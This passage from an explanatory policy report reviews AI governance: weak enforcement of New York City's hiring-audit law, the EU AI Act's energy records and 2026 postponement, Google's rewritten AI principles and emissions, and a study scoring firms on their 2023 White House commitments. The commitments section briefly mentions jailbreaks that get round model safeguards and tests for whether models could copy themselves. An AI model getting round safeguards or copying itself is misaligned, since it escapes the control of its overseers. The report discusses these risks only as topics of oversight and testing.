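DCWP checked 32 companies that had posted bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about the auditors' independence, the data and the way companies had posted the results. Nobody has ruled on these, and one company may account for several. DCWP took the 32 companies from published research on employers with audits, so its review could not have found an employer that used a tool and published no audit.

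For those employers, DCWP relied on complaints, but the complaints system barely worked. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that 75% of auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which audits hiring tools and would gain from stricter enforcement. DCWP also rarely consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

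Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga, who then ran DCWP, had given the City Council part of the explanation a few months earlier. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025), she said that DCWP is "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and that the administration that passed the law had given it no new resources. She also said that DCWP had not received many complaints. The small number of complaints was poor evidence that employers were complying, because most test calls were misrouted.

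Even a perfect hotline might have brought in few complaints, because an applicant would have to know that software had rejected them, that the employer relied on it heavily enough for the law to apply, and that no valid audit existed. Workers can more easily tell when they haven't been paid for a sick day. In 2025 the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) received 525 complaints about sick leave and other protected time off and opened 305 investigations, according to its *Worker Protection Metrics*. DCWP is able to enforce workplace laws, and secured more than $44 million for workers under its main ones that year. The same tables have no line for Local Law 144, though another part of DCWP may handle it.

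Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in June 2025. The Comptroller's auditors said that enforcement actions were rare and poorly documented, and that no one followed up to see whether employers had fixed the problem.

### What the city has done since

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. But it accepted ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised staff training, better tracking, clearer instructions for complaints and more help from the technology office. It also agreed to use interviews and software demonstrations where appropriate, which could show how much weight an employer really gives to a tool.

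But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a way to find violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the problems the auditors had identified. This left the largest gap open, because a better complaints form does little for applicants who don't know they have anything to complain about.

At the start of 2026, New York City got a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and a new DCWP commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the FTC. Mamdani increased DCWP's budget and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new research division for complex investigations and names algorithmic decisions as one of Levine's early priorities. The firm advises employers to list their automated hiring tools now. In the autumn, Levine set out an AI strategy that stresses enforcing existing laws, according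 to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

This may bring the first serious test of Local Law 144, but much of DCWP's new work concerns prices, subscriptions and customer service. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*, a separate 2026 law, calls for a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. A study is useful, but employers were already required to publish audits three years ago.

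New York City can fix its lapse more easily than Washington can fix its own. To begin enforcing Local Law 144, Levine needs only staff and the will to use them, not a new statute, a comment period or a favourable court. A future CFPB would need at least a new rule. But the CFPB's repeal was so visible that opponents sued within five weeks, while the city's failure went on for more than two years before an official audit described it.

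### Where fairness duties have survived or grown

States and private plaintiffs have continued to bring disparate impact claims over AI. In July 2025 Massachusetts settled with the student lender Earnest over claims that its underwriting model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Job applicants over 40 have sued the software company Workday, arguing that its screening tools have a disparate impact on older people. In May 2025 a federal court in California allowed the claim to proceed on behalf of a larger group. The case could matter a great deal for hiring because one vendor's software may screen applicants for thousands of employers, while Local Law 144 places duties on individual employers.

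The federal government still enforces discrimination law when AI is involved, but its priorities have changed. The Justice Department settled with a company over job advertisements written with AI, and Berkshire Associates' *Department of Justice Obtains Settlement Based on AI-Generated Job Advertisements* connects the case to the administration's campaign against "anti-American bias". The consultancy advises that employers can't blame the software, because the government will treat a violation by an AI tool like one by an employee. A firm that stopped checking its tools because of the CFPB's repeal would therefore be making a mistake, even under the current administration.

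Illinois has gone furthest in hiring. Since 1 January 2026, an employer there violates civil rights law if its use of AI in employment decisions has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The law also bans using zip codes as a stand-in for such groups. Employers must tell employees when they use AI for these purposes, but the state postponed the detailed rules for doing so, which were still on hold in June 2026.

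Unlike New York City, which requires an audit but accepts any result, Illinois bans discriminatory results and doesn't make employers publish an audit. Publishing one doesn't exempt an employer from the ban. But without published audits, applicants in Illinois may need a lawsuit or an investigation to get the figures that would reveal a disparity.

Connecticut's law, which takes effect on 1 October 2027, requires less than the city's. Employers will have to tell applicants and employees which tool they use, what it is for and what data it analyses, but they won't need a bias audit. Earlier versions of the bill also required notice of the right to opt out of data processing and a statement of the main reasons for an unfavourable decision, but legislators dropped both.

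A Connecticut provision could still encourage testing. An employer there can't defend itself by saying that the tool made the decision, but a court or the state's human rights commission may consider its anti-bias testing when judging a discrimination claim. An employer that tests its tool, finds a gap and fixes it can cite that work in its defence, whereas in New York City an honest audit with a bad result mainly gives claimants evidence against the employer.

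## What happened to social and environmental goals?

Social and environmental goals mostly entered AI principles without the kind of legal support that decades of discrimination law gave to fairness in lending and hiring. These goals are easiest to trace in the European Union, which published a set of principles in 2019 and adopted a binding law, the AI Act, in 2024.

### From seven requirements to the AI Act

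The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by a group of outside experts, sets seven requirements. The European Union's *Recital 27 Principles for trustworthy and ethical AI*, part of the AI Act's preamble, lists the same seven as non-binding. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties, so whether each requirement is binding depends on what legislators wrote into the Act's articles.

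| Requirement of 2019 | Main provisions in the AI Act | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People must be able to oversee high-risk systems (Article 14) | Binding duty |
| Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Binding duty |
| Privacy and data governance | Data quality (Article 10), with privacy left mostly to the GDPR | Binding duty |
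| Transparency | Instructions for users, labels on AI-generated content, documentation of models (Articles 13, 50 and 53) | Binding duty, partly documentation |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in data (Article 10); diverse development teams (Article 95) | Binding duty for bias, voluntary code for teams |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Records of energy use (Article 53); standards (Article 40); reducing environmental impact (Article 95) | Documentation and voluntary codes |
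| Accountability | Logs, quality management and fines (Articles 12, 17 and 99) | Binding duty |

Most of the binding duties cover only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score borrowers or help run critical infrastructure.

Well-being lost the most between the guidelines and the Act. The guidelines, as reproduced in PANELFIT's *Societal and environmental well-being*, treat society, the environment and "other sentient beings" as stakeholders and express the hope that AI will benefit future generations. The Act's recital still mentions benefiting all human beings and monitoring long-term effects on society and democracy (European Union, 2024). Parts of this survive in the Act's bans, such as the one on social scoring, and in the largest developers' duty to assess risks to society, but no article requires a firm to show that its system benefits anyone.

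In *The Narrowing of Values*, Moats describes how a broad value shrinks. He and a colleague followed a Finnish start-up that helped create public registers of AI systems for Helsinki and Amsterdam. The start-up began with a long list of principles, looked for one it could act on and chose transparency, which came to mean that developers reported information about their own systems. Moats attributes this to the number of parties whose cooperation a project needs, each of which influences what the value can mean in practice, rather than to bad faith. In the AI Act, electricity use was the part of well-being that was easiest to record on a form.

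### What developers have to record about energy

Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to keep technical documentation that includes energy consumption, according to *Energy and resource efficiency* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The duty took effect in August 2025. Developers can meet it by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which includes a form.

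Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 chips for 60 days, and each chip draws one kilowatt, including its share of the cooling. Training takes 20,000 × 1 kW × 1,440 hours, or 28,800 megawatt-hours, and the developer enters that figure on the form. If users then send a billion requests a day at 0.3 watt-hours each, answering them takes 300 megawatt-hours a day. After 96 days, the model has used as much electricity answering requests as it did in training.

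The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has no field for that second amount. For the period after training, it covers only the number of arithmetic operations the model needs for a benchmark task, such as generating 100,000 tokens (word fragments), and the hardware used. An official can't work out the total without also knowing the number of requests.

The public doesn't see the form. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, can ask for an entry only if strictly necessary for its work, and must keep the answer confidential. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk. A developer may enter "N/A" for training energy if it can't make an estimate because a supplier of chips or computing has not provided critical information, but it should say what is missing.

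Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the EU's Ombudsman that this last exemption contradicts the Act and makes the duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). The Commission had told him that it could only accept or reject the code as a whole. In *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the Ombudsman announced an inquiry and asked for a meeting by 20 March 2026. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* later listed the inquiry as ongoing. Lagodinsky had also suggested that the Commission approve the code through a formal legal act, but in July 2026 legislators removed the Commission's power to do so.

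The exemption may matter less than he fears, because the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The AI Office could still argue that a developer who entered "N/A" had broken Article 53. Its case would be stronger with an official method for measuring energy use, but none exists. In November 2024 a Commission official said the method would go into binding rules once it existed (Euronews, 2024). *Article 40* of the Act requires the Commission to request standards on energy and resource use, but according to the Bundesnetzagentur, the standards bodies have not delivered them. In 2026 the Commission was still consulting on how to measure AI's energy use, with a possible energy label to follow, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*.

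The EU's AI Act sets no limit on energy use. Article 95 leaves "minimising the impact of AI systems on environmental sustainability" to voluntary codes of conduct.

### The postponement of 2026

Most of the duties in the stronger rows of the table have not started. They were due in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI in products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. Legislators said the delay was needed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

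The Act's requirements for bias checks and protection against attacks are both delayed because they belong to the same block of rules, so the delay isn't evidence that legislators preferred fairness to security or the reverse. Its effects can also outlast the delay itself, because a system already on the market when the rules begin can generally stay on sale without meeting them as long as its design doesn't change significantly. A vendor that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could sell it unchanged to private employers for years without ever doing the Act's bias checks.

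The same regulation strengthened the Act in places. It banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and it let more firms use sensitive personal data to look for bias, while stating that they don't have to. But it weakened a social goal by changing the requirement that firms ensure their staff understand AI well enough. Firms now have to "support the development" of that understanding and need not guarantee any particular level.

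The energy duty kept its original date. Developers perhaps had little reason to seek a delay, because few people will see the record the duty requires.

### What Google deleted and what it kept

A company can change its AI principles without a legislature's approval. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) recounts how Google wrote its principles in 2018 after an outcry over its part in Project Maven, a US military AI programme. Google did not renew the Maven contract, and its principles listed applications it would not pursue. It replaced the text of the principles on 4 February 2025.

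| Subject | 2018 | February 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social benefit | First of seven objectives; go ahead where likely benefits substantially exceed foreseeable risks | No objective of its own; nearly the same weighing of benefits and risks, under "bold innovation" | Reworded |
| Overall harm | Will not pursue technologies likely to cause it | Testing and safeguards to reduce harmful outcomes | Weakened |
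| Weapons | Will not design or deploy AI for them | Not mentioned | Deleted |
| Surveillance | Will not pursue it where it violates internationally accepted norms | Not mentioned | Deleted |
| International law and human rights | Will not pursue technologies whose purpose contravenes them | One of the aims of human oversight and due diligence | Weakened |

Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025) quotes part of the replacement, in which Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". Because this is a promise about procedure, Google can sign a weapons contract that would have broken the old clause and still meet the new one by reviewing the contract first.

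Google kept its commitment to social benefit almost unchanged, probably because it judges the benefits itself and the promise had never constrained it much. In finance, precise duties lasted better than vague ones, but a statute and a regulator backed those duties. When a firm can rewrite its own principles at will, it has the most reason to remove precise promises, because they are the most likely to restrict its business.

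Google defended the change in a blog post, arguing that democracies should lead in developing AI, guided by values such as freedom and equality (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). One can accept that argument and still regret the loss of the surveillance clause, which only ruled out surveillance that broke international norms. In a letter two weeks later, the Office of Senator Markey (2025) objected that Google had reversed a key promise. The letter wasn't binding, though it could embarrass the company. Google's principles no longer rule out building weapons, but the deletion doesn't prove that Google went on to build them.

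### Google's climate pledge

Google has kept its environmental goals. By 2030, it aims to halve its operational emissions and some of its supply-chain emissions from 2019 levels, and to run entirely on carbon-free energy. It calls the emissions goal "intentionally aspirational", according to Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals*.

The results for 2025, which Google published in June 2026, depend heavily on what one measures.

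| Measure | Change in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Electricity demand | Up 37% |
| Operational emissions, from its own fuel and the power it buys | Down 2% |
| Total emissions, including suppliers | Up 16% |

The first two figures come from Google's *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, and the third from Holmberg (2026), *Google, Amazon emissions rise sharply, driven by AI boom*. Google attributes the fall in operational emissions to its clean energy purchases. The rise in total emissions came largely from building AI infrastructure, according to ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals “Getting Harder”*.

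Trellis reports that emissions have risen by more than 80% since 2019. If that figure covers roughly the same sources as the pledge, then for every 100 tons the company emitted in 2019, it now emits about 180 and has to reach 50 by 2030. That would require a cut of 72% in five years, or about 23% every year. The company's emissions grew by 11% in 2024 and 16% in 2025.

The pledge had some effect. Google's power consumption rose by 250% from its 2019 level over the same period, so its emissions per unit of electricity have roughly halved. In 2025 the company also contracted for a record 12 gigawatts of clean energy, according to S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026). But the pledge did not limit the AI expansion that is now putting its 2030 target out of reach, and Google faces no penalty for missing it.

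Google at least publishes enough data for outsiders to make this calculation. Amazon also reported a sharp rise in emissions for 2025. But company totals don't separate AI from services such as video and search, and the policy brief *Beyond the Energy Efficiency Directive* notes that technology companies restrict access to data that could show how much AI consumes.

### Why these goals are hard to enforce

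Google's three figures illustrate the lack of an agreed measure. A regulator penalising the company for 2025 would first have to choose between a fall of 2% and a rise of 16%, and then decide how much of either to attribute to AI. The French communications regulator, Arcep (2025), supports a common framework for measuring AI's environmental impact. Social benefit would be harder to measure, since nobody has proposed a unit for it that a court could use.

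Emissions from a data centre also don't cause the kind of individual harm that led Greece to fine Clearview. They add slightly to a harm that everybody shares, so no resident can trace a loss to a particular model. Neighbours may have a claim over noise or water, but it would fall under planning or environmental law. The complaint about energy records came from a politician rather than someone claiming a personal loss. It went to the Ombudsman, who examines the conduct of EU institutions and cannot order a developer to do anything.

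Responsibility for social and environmental goals is also scattered. The EU's AI Office can require developers to report energy use, but the AI Act gives it no power to make them use less electricity. Energy regulators deal with grids and data centres, and no authority anywhere has the job of checking whether AI benefits humanity.

### Should firms have these duties at all?

There is a respectable case against enforcing the social and environmental commitments in AI principles. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether it comes from a chatbot or a cement works. A carbon price or a cleaner grid would address both sources, while a rule specific to AI would address only the chatbot. Google can buy clean power but can't rebuild the electricity network, which it blames for part of its slow progress. Voters may also reasonably prefer that elected governments decide what is good for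 society.

The EU has moved much of the environmental goal into energy policy. According to Enlit, it created a reporting scheme for data centres in March 2024 and has since proposed rules for rating them. Agence Europe's *Commission banking on artificial intelligence and digitalisation to optimise operation of grids* adds that the Commission is drafting a model agreement between public authorities, data centre operators and energy companies. A data centre has an electricity meter and a known operator, which makes it far easier to regulate than an AI model that runs in many buildings at once.

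Policymakers still need information that only firms have, and firms still make some choices themselves, such as which model answers a simple question. A policy paper on the website of Germany's environment ministry proposes that data centres publish independently audited reports and that platforms let users set the most efficient suitable model as their default. Both proposals would impose narrow duties that an inspector could check.

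Some social and environmental goals survive as public programmes. In 2026, legislators relaxed firms' duty to train staff, but told the Commission and national governments to support firms' training efforts. They also told the Commission to publish practical examples. Germany's environment ministry has supported guidelines and checklists for sustainable AI, which the Bundesnetzagentur recommends to firms. Such help reaches small companies that cannot afford a compliance department, but it lasts only while it is funded, and firms can ignore it.

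## How well did AI developers keep their promises to the White House?

Researchers later scored AI developers on all the promises they made to the White House in 2023, which allows a comparison across values that energy records and climate pledges don't. By the end of 2024 the companies had published evidence for about half of what the researchers looked for. They scored best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models from theft. Fairness hardly figures in the results, because the detailed text of the promises barely mentions it.

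### The eight commitments

Seven companies signed the voluntary commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. The White House fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) grouped the eight commitments under safety, security and trust. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* notes that this grouping emphasizes national security, whereas other frameworks often list it alongside privacy and fairness.

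The promises had no penalties attached. When the White House announced them, the Associated Press pointed out that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable (*White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, PBS, 2023). The companies also intended to follow them only until regulation covered the same issues.

The commitments were narrower than the publicity suggested. The July version covered only generative models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September version covered only those more powerful than each company's own best model. A company that released a weaker model could therefore skip the promised tests without breaking its commitment.

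### How the researchers scored them

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on the wording of the eight commitments. A company earned a point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, news reports and outside analyses did not count.

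Two of the researchers scored all 480 items separately and agreed on 363 (75.6%). The whole team then discussed the other 117. Companies earned about half of the points, so two people scoring at random would have agreed about 50% of the time. The two researchers' agreement was roughly halfway between that and perfect, which is respectable given how vague some of the promises are, but small differences between scores mean little.

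A zero means only that the researchers did not find enough evidence. Salesforce, for example, reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It received no point for them because it had not shown that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security.

| Commitment | Average score | Indicator met most often | Indicator met least often |
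|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 35% | Using outside testers (8 of 16) | Covering all the listed risks (2) |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | Joining a forum (16) | Sharing with government (2) |
| Protecting model weights | 23%, or 17% without default points | Security controls for weights (5) | Detecting insider threats (2) |
| Outside reporting of flaws | 34% | Adding AI to an existing reward scheme (7) | Starting a new scheme (4) |
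| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | Marking images (15, tied with two others) | Marking audio (14) |
| Public reporting | 64% | Describing capabilities (16) | Publishing safety evaluations or the results of adversarial tests (5 each) |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Safety research (12) | Empowering trust and safety teams (2) |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% | Supporting research on them (9) | Helping citizens understand AI (0) |

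The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%) and Apple last with four (13%), though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership added at most two points to a company's score, which explains only a small part of that gap.

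The 34% score for outside reporting of flaws is probably too low. The companies promised either to set up rewards for people who find weaknesses in their systems or to include AI in their existing reward schemes. Wang and colleagues made each option a separate indicator, so a company that chose only one, as the text allowed, scored 50%. Eight of the 16 companies had done at least one, so half met the commitment as written.

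### Why marking AI content scored so high

The fifth commitment asks companies to help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, for example with a watermark or a record of a file's origin. Eight of the companies had main models that produced neither audio nor images, so Wang and colleagues gave each of them all four points by default. They also gave Amazon one point by default because its model didn't produce audio.

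Companies received 59 of a possible 64 points, or 92%, but 33 of those were the default points. Without them, companies earned 26 of 31 points, or 84%, which still puts the commitment first by a wide margin.

The eight companies that did make such models had a common technical standard to follow, and six of them sat on the steering committee of the coalition that wrote it. Of the other two, Stability AI missed only the point for audio. Apple had said it would label AI-generated images but had not shown that it did, and it scored zero.

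### Did companies protect their models from theft?

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission and remove its safeguards. In the third commitment, companies promised to keep weights in a secure environment, give access only to staff who need it, and watch for insiders who might steal them.

The study gives the average score for this commitment as either 17% or 22.9%, varying between versions and even within the same version. The appendix shows that the difference comes from Palantir, which received all three points by default because the researchers did not consider it a developer of frontier models. Companies earned 11 of 48 points (22.9%) with Palantir's three included and 8 of 48 (16.7%) without them.

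The lower figure fits the evidence better, since the researchers found nothing to show that Palantir protected any weights. It also matches the study's count of 11 companies with a score of zero, which includes Palantir. Leaving Palantir out would give 8 of 45 points, or 18%, with ten companies at zero. Protecting weights ranks last under any of these figures.

The main objection to this result is that a company may have good security but keep the details private, because describing who can access the weights, and how, might help a thief. Also, only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required the companies to publish information, so they did not break a promise by saying nothing about their security.

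Wang and colleagues accept that full disclosure could weaken security. But they argue that it is fair to judge the companies by what they disclose, because the companies made their commitments in public and say they support transparency. They add that each of the three indicators was met by at least one company. Anthropic's published policy indicated that it had an insider-risk programme, and OpenAI described a service that controls access to its weights. If these companies could disclose this much safely, others probably could too.

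That is a good argument for disclosing more, because a thief learns little from hearing that a company watches for insider threats. But the score still doesn't measure security. The Australian regulator ASIC could ask financial firms for their internal policies, and it found that nearly all the firms covered security. Wang and colleagues could read only what developers chose to publish, so the difference between the two results may be due more to access than to conduct. The promise also matters less for companies such as Stability AI that release their weights publicly, since it protects a model only until its release.

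Asking the companies directly yielded little more. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, asked signers what they had done about each commitment. Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon, described how the company encrypts customers' data but did not mention model weights. In the same published set of emails, Google answered the commitment to protect model weights by saying that it stores its models on its own infrastructure, where it can apply its security framework. It also described an industry coalition but did not mention insider threats in that answer.

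### Privacy, children and public education

The last two commitments cover values that are harder to reduce to a yes or no.

| Indicator | Companies credited, out of 16 | What earned the point | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 12 | Scale AI's test for knowledge useful in making weapons of mass destruction | Adobe's research on fairness |
| Child protection | 11 | Microsoft's partnership with the child-safety group Thorn | A policy of only funding outside research |
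| Privacy | 10 | Salesforce's tool for reducing personal data in prompts | Nvidia's publications, which showed no concrete steps |
| Training for students and workers | 8 | Amazon's free AI courses | Anthropic's courses on using its own model |
| Trust and safety teams | 2 | Google's team, which reviews products before launch | Microsoft's responsible AI council |
| Public understanding of AI | 0 | Nothing | A one-off Microsoft series with the comedian Trevor Noah |

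Although the method was the same throughout, some indicators were much easier to meet than others. A partnership was enough to earn the point for child protection, so Meta received it even though, as Wang and colleagues note, the encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The point for public understanding required a lasting programme that covered the nature, capabilities, limitations and impact of AI. Microsoft and OpenAI's $2 million fund for AI education did not count because its description covered only capabilities.

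The gap between 11 companies and none therefore partly reflects how strict the researchers were. A more lenient reading would have credited a few companies with helping the public understand AI, but probably not many, because the researchers found no relevant evidence for several of them.

The result for trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse and other harms on a company's services, is more troubling. Within days of the first signing, Tech Brew (2023) reported that Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, saw recent cuts to such teams as a reason for scepticism. Only Google and Inflection later published evidence that their teams had real authority. The score doesn't prove that the other 14 companies had weak teams, because a company could lose the point by giving the work to a committee with a different name.

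### How fairness dropped out

In the heading of the seventh commitment, companies promise to prioritise research on the risks AI poses to society, "including on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination, and protecting privacy". In the explanation that follows, they commit to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children and managing risks proactively. The explanation does not mention bias or discrimination.

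*White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that the companies agreed to these things only "generally", which is another weakness in the explanation.

Wang and colleagues took the indicators for this commitment from the explanation, so privacy got its own indicator and fairness did not. Adobe is the clearest example. It had published research on bias and fairness in language models, which the heading promises, but the researchers gave it no point because they did not count fairness research as safety research and had no other indicator for it. A company could therefore score nothing despite doing what the heading says, and could receive full marks for the seventh commitment while ignoring bias.

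Fairness does come up elsewhere in the scoring, always as one example of a societal risk:

- Seven companies earned the point for internal red-teaming, which had to cover societal risks among other things.
- Only Anthropic and OpenAI earned the point for testing all the listed risks, one of which was "bias and discrimination".
- Seven companies earned the point for reporting on their models' societal risks.

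Even the last of these is weak evidence about fairness. Amazon earned the point for tests on hate speech, political misinformation and extremism, and OpenAI earned it for work on weapons risks and the effects on different occupations. Of the seven explanations the researchers gave for awarding the point, only those for Anthropic and Cohere mention bias. Some of the other five companies may also have tested for it, but the scores don't show which.

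The White House publicly announced a stronger promise than the one the researchers scored. In its July fact sheet, it described bias and threats to privacy as dangers and said the companies would commit to "rolling out AI that mitigates them". This promise covers products, which affect people more directly than research does. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) repeated it in September. But the three-page document that set out the commitments in detail has no such clause in its explanation of the seventh commitment, so anyone who wanted to hold a company to the promise would have had to rely on a government press release.

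Developers could keep the detailed promise under the seventh commitment without doing any work on fairness, and the most thorough assessment of the commitments was not designed to detect whether they did such work. None of this shows that they stopped working on fairness.

### What journalists found after a year

Several news outlets checked on the original seven signers well before the study appeared. MIT Technology Review contacted all of them around the first anniversary, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found good evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less evidence of information sharing, reporting of flaws by outsiders and public reporting. Hindi (2024) reports in *Hickok* that Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan, saw some good practices but told the magazine that the companies were "nowhere near"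 developing safe and trustworthy AI.

The regulatory news service MLex quotes an interviewee named Buchanan, who took a more favourable view. He said the companies had kept one promise by publishing a report on testing and performance with each major new system. The later scores partly support this. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only five published evaluations of severe risks, and only five published the results of adversarial tests.

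Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* looked more closely at how well companies met the commitments. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most of them, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta, for example, rewarded people for reporting flaws, but their schemes excluded important problems such as "jailbreaks" (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). All three still earned a point for these schemes in the later study.

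Stein-Perlman also said that Microsoft and Meta did not seem to test whether their models could copy themselves, a risk that the commitments name. The study reached the same conclusion and gave neither company the point for covering all the listed risks. Meta told Transformer that it tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a first step towards self-copying.

The two accounts conflict on OpenAI. Transformer reported that the company's reward scheme excluded problems with the models themselves, while Wang and colleagues cited an OpenAI page from 2023 and gave the company full marks for extending the scheme to such problems. They may have interpreted the same rules differently. The 100% score warrants caution.

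Red-teaming shows the limits of a yes-or-no score even better. OpenAI received all three points, two for testing described in its report on its o1 model and one for setting up a network of outside experts. Transformer cites an earlier Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal tests of another model, GPT-4o, in one week. According to a whistleblower, the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. Both accounts can be true, since a company can employ outside testers and cover every listed risk but still give the testers too little time. Journalists could use evidence from insiders, which the researchers had excluded so that every company would be judged on its own publications.

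### Did the promises change what companies did?

The scores don't show whether the promises changed what the companies did, because nobody measured what they were doing before they signed. Some of the credited work is older than the promises. Meta earned two points for a climate partnership and a training programme that it had described in 2022, and Salesforce earned its point for child protection through a task force documented in 2019. This work may well have continued after 2023, but the promises can hardly have prompted it.

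Companies also judged their own compliance generously. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing documents about its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond what was already public. Anthropic was more helpful: it published a page listing each of its commitments beside the steps it had taken, so outsiders can at least check the claims one by one.

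Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, fit each company's business and require public proof, such as a report after six months. They find some of these features in a separate set of White House commitments from 2024 on sexual images made or shared without consent, which gave Meta and Microsoft different tasks because they run different services. Harris (2024) told the Senate that the voluntary agreements were "positive steps" but "not enough".

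The results describe the companies at the end of 2024. Newer models have since replaced those the scores were based on, such as o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of the evidence is also dated. Google's point for its trust and safety team was based on reviews under its AI principles, which it rewrote five weeks after the cut-off. The reviews may have continued after that, but a new assessment would be needed to confirm that.

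The companies' promises outlasted the Biden administration, which had obtained them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was later rescinded, but as Wang and colleagues note, this did not undo the promises. By then many of the same companies had made further safety promises at a summit in Seoul. The White House had never set up a way to monitor the promises made to it, so a company could stop keeping one while leaving it published.

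## Does work on security and privacy crowd out fairness?

The evidence points mostly to firms neglecting fairness, and to product deadlines competing with it, rather than to security or privacy work displacing it. Fairness had weaker support than privacy or security among Australian financial firms, and it almost disappeared from the detailed text of the White House promises, but neglect alone could produce the same gaps. Privacy law does get in the way when a firm needs to know people's ethnicity or religion to test a model for bias.

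### How extra work on one task can shrink another

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied employers who want several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Teachers might respond by drilling the basic skills tested and spending less time on curiosity and creative thinking. The plan harms whatever the test leaves out if the two kinds of teaching compete for the teacher's time, but it helps both if teaching basic skills makes the rest easier to teach.

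A simplified version, without their treatment of risk and measurement error, can describe a compliance team that works on security and fairness. Call the team's effort on security *s* and its effort on fairness *f*. The effort costs the team

½(*s*² + *f*²) + *k*·*s*·*f*

and earns it *a*·*s* + *b*·*f*. The rewards *a* and *b* stand for anything that makes the effort worthwhile, such as a bonus, an avoided fine or the satisfaction of doing the right thing. The number *k*, which lies between −1 and 1, describes how the tasks interact. If *k* is positive, effort on one task makes effort on the other more costly. If it is negative, each makes the other cheaper.

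The team does best by adding effort to each task until the last bit costs as much as it earns, which means that *s* + *k*·*f* = *a* and *f* + *k*·*s* = *b*. Solving for fairness gives

*f* = (*b* − *k*·*a*) / (1 − *k*²).

Now suppose the reward for fairness stays at 0.6 while the reward for security rises from 0.6 to 1, perhaps because a regulator introduces large fines for breaches.

| How the tasks interact | Fairness effort when *a* = 0.6 | Fairness effort when *a* = 1 |
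|---|---|---|
| They compete (*k* = 0.5) | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| They are independent (*k* = 0) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| They help each other (*k* = −0.5) | 1.20 | 1.47 |

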